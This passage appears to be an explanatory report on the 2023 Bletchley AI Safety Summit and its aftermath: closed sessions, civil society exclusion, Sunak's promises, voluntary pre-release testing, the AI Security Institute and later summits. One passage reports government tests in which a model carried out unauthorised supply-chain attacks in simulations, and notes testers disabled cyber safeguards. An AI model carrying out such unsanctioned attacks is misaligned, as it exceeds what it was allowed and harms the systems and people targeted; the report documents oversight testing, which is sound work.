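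The Chair's Summary omits the pause. McLean's group wanted an off-switch built into new AI designs, but the Chair's Summary limits it to critical infrastructure and equivalent uses. The government may have dropped the pause because few people supported it, because some government objected, or because the host didn't like it.

### Where participants saw disagreement

Ciaran Martin, the former cyber security chief, found "a very polite but fundamental disagreement" during much of the first day. In his essay for the Blavatnik School of Government, he divides the participants into those who feared human extinction, optimists, and "securo-pragmatists" like himself, who consider AI's dangers serious but manageable. He puts Meta firmly among the optimists and names two of its representatives, chief AI scientist Yann LeCun and head of global affairs Nick Clegg. He writes that fears of extinction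 dominated some of the discussions, "but by no means all". His labels favour his own camp, but no official document shows as clearly who disagreed with whom.

MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked Clifford which points had been hardest to agree. He wouldn't discuss negotiations or "individual contributions in closed sessions", but he named three unresolved themes: open-source models, whether bias and unequal economic effects count as safety issues, and how countries without leading AI companies fit in. He didn't mention a pause. Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, told Perrigo that people in her discussions largely agreed on looking beyond a simple choice between open and closed models, but differed on what to do instead. She thought the summit had too many other topics to cover to settle the question.

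### Complaints about secrecy and exclusion

Reporters could not get near the discussions. UKTN describes a media centre in a separate building, where journalists who left without permission and a government chaperone risked being challenged by security or police. One prominent journalist compared the summit to an event run by the Chinese state. UKTN also noted that the Bletchley Declaration uses the word "transparency" four times.

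Campaigners and researchers who did get in complained instead that too few of them were invited. Twelve organisations and individuals signed CDT's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023), issued on the first day, which protests that the organisers had invited only "a small subset" of civil society. The signatories, including Schaake, who had chaired a roundtable, wanted binding rules and independent testing, and objected to treating a narrow part of the industry as the main experts on risk. Kak told the second day's meeting that she was one of "woefully few" civil society voices in the room; the AI Now Institute's *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* puts the number at three.

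Vidushi Marda, a Bangalore-based delegate from the non-profit REAL ML, asked Perrigo why most of the civil society groups were American or British. Late invitations probably contributed. Hall and Ray, writing for the University of Southampton, note that participants from outside government were invited a month or less beforehand, when a British visa took three weeks on average. Marda also said that most of the consequential decisions were "pretty opaque to us, even though we are in the room". Recordings of the roundtables would not have made those decisions clearer to her if they were made elsewhere.

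Unions protesting from outside the summit joined civil society groups in an open letter, with more than 100 organisations complaining of a "missed opportunity". Mary Towers of the Trades Union Congress argued that everyone needed a say if AI was to work, according to Computer Weekly. Van Huffelen agreed that future summits should include unions and "ordinary people". In Partnership on AI's *UK AI Safety Summit*, Finlay praises a "remarkable civil society contingent", though she too was reminded of who was missing.

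The organisers answered only part of this criticism. Mian told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that some of the reporting on who felt left out was "slightly overdone", and that the groups invited did not all care about the same kind of risk. That is a fair reply to the suspicion that the guest list was chosen to suit one side, but it doesn't address the small number of groups or the absence of unions. The government also pointed to its consultations before the summit, saying that the views of business leaders, civil society and academics had "helped shape" the discussions.

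### The case for closed talks

Neither Clifford nor Mian gave MPs a general reason for closing the first day's roundtables. Clifford cited security cooperation to explain why Sunak's session was restricted to certain countries, and said only that his reasons for not repeating individual contributions were "obvious". When discussing the AI Safety Institute's work, Mian said that testing for national security risks could not be fully open.

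A good general argument for privacy, which neither of them made, is that ministers and executives speak more freely when a stray remark won't become a headline or a negotiating position. A company is more likely to admit that it doesn't understand its own product, and an official can raise the possibility of a pause without committing a government to one. Van Huffelen's account fits this argument, since despite her criticism she valued having researchers, governments and companies argue intensely around one table. Hall and Ray suggested that a larger summit might combine open dialogues with closed talks between governments, as UN climate conferences do.

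Privacy is a reason to leave out names, but the chairs' summaries leave out much more. The government could have reported that most companies opposed a pause, or that only one delegate wanted one, without identifying anyone. It evidently saw no harm in giving rough numbers, because the Chair's Summary, published a day later, distinguishes between "multiple participants" and "several attendees".

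## Sunak's closing press conference and what became of its promises

Sunak closed the summit on the afternoon of 2 November with the last of the three public sessions. He said its achievements would "tip the balance in favour of humanity", and Sunak listed four of them:

1. a shared international statement on the risks of AI, the Bletchley Declaration
2. an expert report on the state of AI science, with Yoshua Bengio in charge
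3. an agreement between governments and companies to test new models before release
4. a series of further summits, with South Korea and France as the next hosts

When Sunak spoke, only the first was finished and the other three were promises. He promised more on testing than the participants had put in writing.

### The questions

One reporter asked whether a non-binding agreement with companies was enough without legislation behind it. LBC's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models* (2023) quotes Sunak's answer at length. He argued for waiting because passing laws takes time and a government needs to know exactly what it is legislating for, which the new AI Safety Institute would help it find out. But he conceded that "ultimately, binding requirements will likely be necessary", as long as they rested on evidence from the institute's tests. A week earlier he had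 said only that countries shouldn't rush to regulate. He did not give a date or say what evidence would be enough.

Asked whether AI would take people's jobs, Sunak said it was best seen as a "co-pilot" that helps people work more efficiently. His example, according to The Spectator's *Sunak’s AI summit has achieved little on its own* (2023), was the backlog in benefits tribunals, which the same person could clear faster with AI. The example suits his argument because a backlog guarantees more work to do, whereas an employer without one might use the time saved to cut staff.

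Reporters also raised Donelan's remark to Times Radio that a *Terminator*-style takeover by machines was "one potential area where it could lead", though with several stages in between. Sunak did not distance himself from the remark.

Sunak was also asked why his conversation with Elon Musk that evening would not be livestreamed, and whether he was worried about what Musk might say. He replied that he was delighted Musk had attended and that the summit mattered more than any one individual. *Rishi Sunak declares achievements of AI summit ‘will tip the balance’* describes this as a dodge, which is fair, since he gave no reason. Musk had just posted a cartoon in which animals apparently representing the UK, the EU, the US and China warn of AI's catastrophic risks while longing to develop it first.

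### The conversation with Musk

Sunak interviewed Musk on stage at a business reception in Lancaster House, a government mansion in London. The conversation was not broadcast live, although LBC had called it a "televised talk" in a report published beforehand. Musk's social network, X, streamed it afterwards, according to Kinnard's (2023) Associated Press report, *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*, and ITV News' *Elon Musk tells Rishi Sunak AI will bring a time*. It lasted about 50 minutes, and journalists could not ask questions.

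Musk's forecast for jobs was much starker than the co-pilot answer. He predicted a point would come "where no job is needed" and people would live on a "universal high income", though they might struggle to find meaning. He wanted humanoid robots to have an off-switch in case a software update made them unfriendly. He also backed the invitation to China and compared regulators to referees in sport.

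Gill (2023) called the conversation "oddly deferential" in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, an article for the Institute for Government think tank. He objected that a prime minister had interviewed a businessman on the businessman's own platform and had not challenged his claims about work and friendship.

### The expert report

Sunak took the idea for the State of the Science report from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research. He said "the whole international community" had agreed to it and that every country would nominate experts, but the UK government's statement on the report mentioned support only from the countries represented at Bletchley. In its press release for the day, the UK government (2023) said the report would assess existing research on frontier AI's capabilities and risks, set priorities for new research and inform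 later summits.

Governments and researchers have kept this promise more fully than the other two. Bengio's team published an interim version in May 2024, days before the Seoul summit. The first full edition came out in January 2025 under a new name, the International AI Safety Report, and the second in February 2026. The team also issued two shorter updates in autumn 2025 because the field was moving too fast for a yearly report.

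The comparison with the climate panel is only partly right. Governments approve the panel's main summaries line by line, whereas for Bengio's report they nominated advisers and left the content to the writers. That makes the report quicker to produce and harder for any one government to weaken. It also means that no government has had to endorse the findings.

### What the safety-testing statement committed anyone to

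Ten countries joined the session on testing: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The EU joined as well. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. In the statement, which the UK government published as chair, they recognised the importance of working together to test the next generation of models for risks to national security, safety and society. They divided the work as follows:

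- Developers have a responsibility to devise and run safety tests, and to find technical ways of reducing the risks.
- Governments have a growing role in making sure that outsiders evaluate frontier models developed within their own countries, both before and after deployment.
- Governments also plan, "depending on their circumstances", to invest in public testing, to share results with countries where a model will be deployed if they can do so safely, and to work towards common methods and standards.
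- The UK's new institute would build its evaluation process in time for the next generation of models, including those due in 2024.

The statement is voluntary and commits the companies to little. In it, no company promises to hand over a model. It sets no minimum time for testing and doesn't cover what should happen if a model fails. The UK's task is the only one with anything like a deadline.

Sunak called this a "landmark agreement" to test new models before their release. The companies' promise of access appears in his speech instead, where he welcomed their agreement to "deepen the privileged access" the UK already had. Kinnard names OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Inflection among the companies that agreed. But the first three had already promised the UK "early or priority access" in June, and Perrigo noted that Sunak did not say what the new agreement added.

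He also did not say what form the access would take. According to Perrigo, governments might receive a model's "weights", the numbers it learns in training, or they might only be able to send it questions through an interface. With the weights, testers can retrain a model to see what it could do if misused. Through an ordinary interface, they see roughly what a customer sees, unless the company switches off its safeguards for them.

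Richard Marles, deputy prime minister of Australia, which took part in the session, said in the British press release that voluntary commitments were good but "will not be meaningful without more accountability".

### Did the companies keep to it?

Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading developers had not yet let the institute test a new model before release. By the end of that year, the British and American institutes had jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Sunak had wanted the institute to be ready for the models of 2024, and it was ready for some of them.

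In February 2025 the government, by then Labour, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on dangers such as weapons, cyber-attacks and serious crime, not on bias or free speech. The institute therefore dropped bias, one of the "social harms" Sunak had listed in his closing speech.

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) calls the institute "highly effective". It credits the institute with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before deployment, and with drawing technical talent into government despite paying less than the private sector. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, and several use the institute's testing software.

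The AI Security Institute's recent tests have produced worrying results. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests run before OpenAI released the model, in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. On 1 December the institute published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), in which both models solved its hardest hacking exercise yet, a company network with no deliberately planted way in. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show the models' capabilities rather than what an ordinary user could get from them.

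The voluntary arrangement broke down temporarily in September 2026. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until American agencies had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, citing Politico). An American official said this was "because they're American companies" and that the aim was to secure US systems first. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute, announcing that it was available only to a group of American organisations.

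Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the request also covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The companies had launched all three on 22 September, so if the reports were right, the public got these models before the government's testers did.

The Trump administration then changed its mind. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in the Straits Times based on the Telegraph's reporting, said on 12 October that American developers could again give Britain early access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days, and conclude that the institute can no longer assume it will have access.

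The 2023 statement never obliged the companies to provide a model, so they did not breach it. The White House could even have found some support in it, since it gives each government a role in evaluating models developed in its own country, and eight of the ten companies in the session were American. Sunak had nevertheless told the public that governments and companies would test models together before release. Keeping that promise requires both the companies and the White House to be willing.

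### Has Britain passed a law?

Britain has no law on frontier AI safety. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation of the companies developing the most powerful models, but the party won the election and has not passed it. *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026 by the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the UK's framework, including that there is no legal power to obtain a model for testing, no duty on companies to report incidents and no power to stop a release.

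The government has moved towards one such power. In October it proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). A month later, the committee still listed access to models as a gap.

Ministers have given different reasons for not going further. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports his argument that Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build superintelligence (AI that surpasses human abilities), and that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, said Narayan was overstating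 the position. A developer who trains on unlicensed material risks being sued by its owners, which is not the same as a ban. Narayan's argument also does not cover models built abroad, and the models that the institute struggled to get in September were all American.

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, gave a better reason on 6 December. Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* that he told the BBC Britain might lose access to the most advanced models if it passed its own law. He also opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release. Officials reportedly fear that the institute could lose its early access to American systems if a new regulator is created. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, argues that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

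Reynolds's worry is reasonable, because a company can launch elsewhere first and make a small market wait. But Britain lost early access in September without having passed any law, so avoiding legislation does not guarantee keeping it. Sunak expected voluntary testing to supply the evidence for binding rules, whereas three years later Reynolds sees protecting that testing as a reason not to write them.

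### The summits that followed

The British press release of 2 November promised a "mini virtual summit", co-hosted by South Korea, within six months, and an in-person summit in France after a year. Both took place, but the Seoul summit was almost three weeks late and the Paris summit was about three months late.

| Host city | Date | Name | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul | May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Sixteen companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks |
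| Paris | February 2025 | AI Action Summit | A joint statement that the US and the UK declined to sign |
| New Delhi | February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | A declaration centred on spreading AI's benefits more widely |
| Geneva | Planned for 2027 | – | – |

The Seoul summit added the most to what was agreed at Bletchley. Companies there promised, again voluntarily, to say in advance what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below that level. A Chinese company, Zhipu AI, was among them, whereas the testing session at Bletchley had included no Chinese participants.

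Sunak had announced a series of "international safety summits". The summits have continued, but their purpose is broader than the one he gave them, and their title no longer includes the word "safety". At the third summit, in Paris, the British government refused to sign the statement, partly because it thought the text did not deal sufficiently with national security.

Britain is now looking to the G20. Breese reports that Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told his party's conference he would put AI "centre stage" during the UK's G20 presidency in 2027 and then develop a new global code. The business committee is also gathering evidence on an international convention on AI safety, which would go further than a code if it bound the countries that joined.

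### The verdicts of the time

Gill thought Sunak could fairly call the summit a success. He wrote that, two weeks earlier, the announcements would have looked like "the upper end of plausible outcomes", though the aims were narrow. Connor Leahy, chief executive of the AI safety company Conjecture and one of the most outspoken people on existential risk, told Perrigo that the UK had done "something really phenomenal". He added that such meetings lay the groundwork for policy but do not make it.

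The Spectator argued that Sunak had been forced to acknowledge that Britain would not lead the world on AI safety, since he now spoke of two institutes, one British and one American. It also doubted the testing agreement, saying the government could not enforce it and had a poor record of working with technology companies. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, objected to the setting. She told Perrigo that the government was stretching the mythology of Bletchley to get close to the American AI industry.

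Later events support Gill on the institute and the expert report, both of which have lasted and produced substantial work. He overstated the agreement on testing, describing it as one "for developers to submit their models". He also suggested that voluntary arrangements could quickly become legal requirements in the United States and Europe. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, but The Straits Times says Donald Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for binding safety requirements. His position may be shifting, since his AI task force said in October 2026 that developers must report security incidents.

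Gill's warning that the high point of British influence "may already have passed" looks half right. Bloomberg, as cited by Stan, calls the British institute the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, yet a request from Washington interrupted its work. The Spectator correctly identified the agreement's weakness, but expected the companies to cause the trouble.
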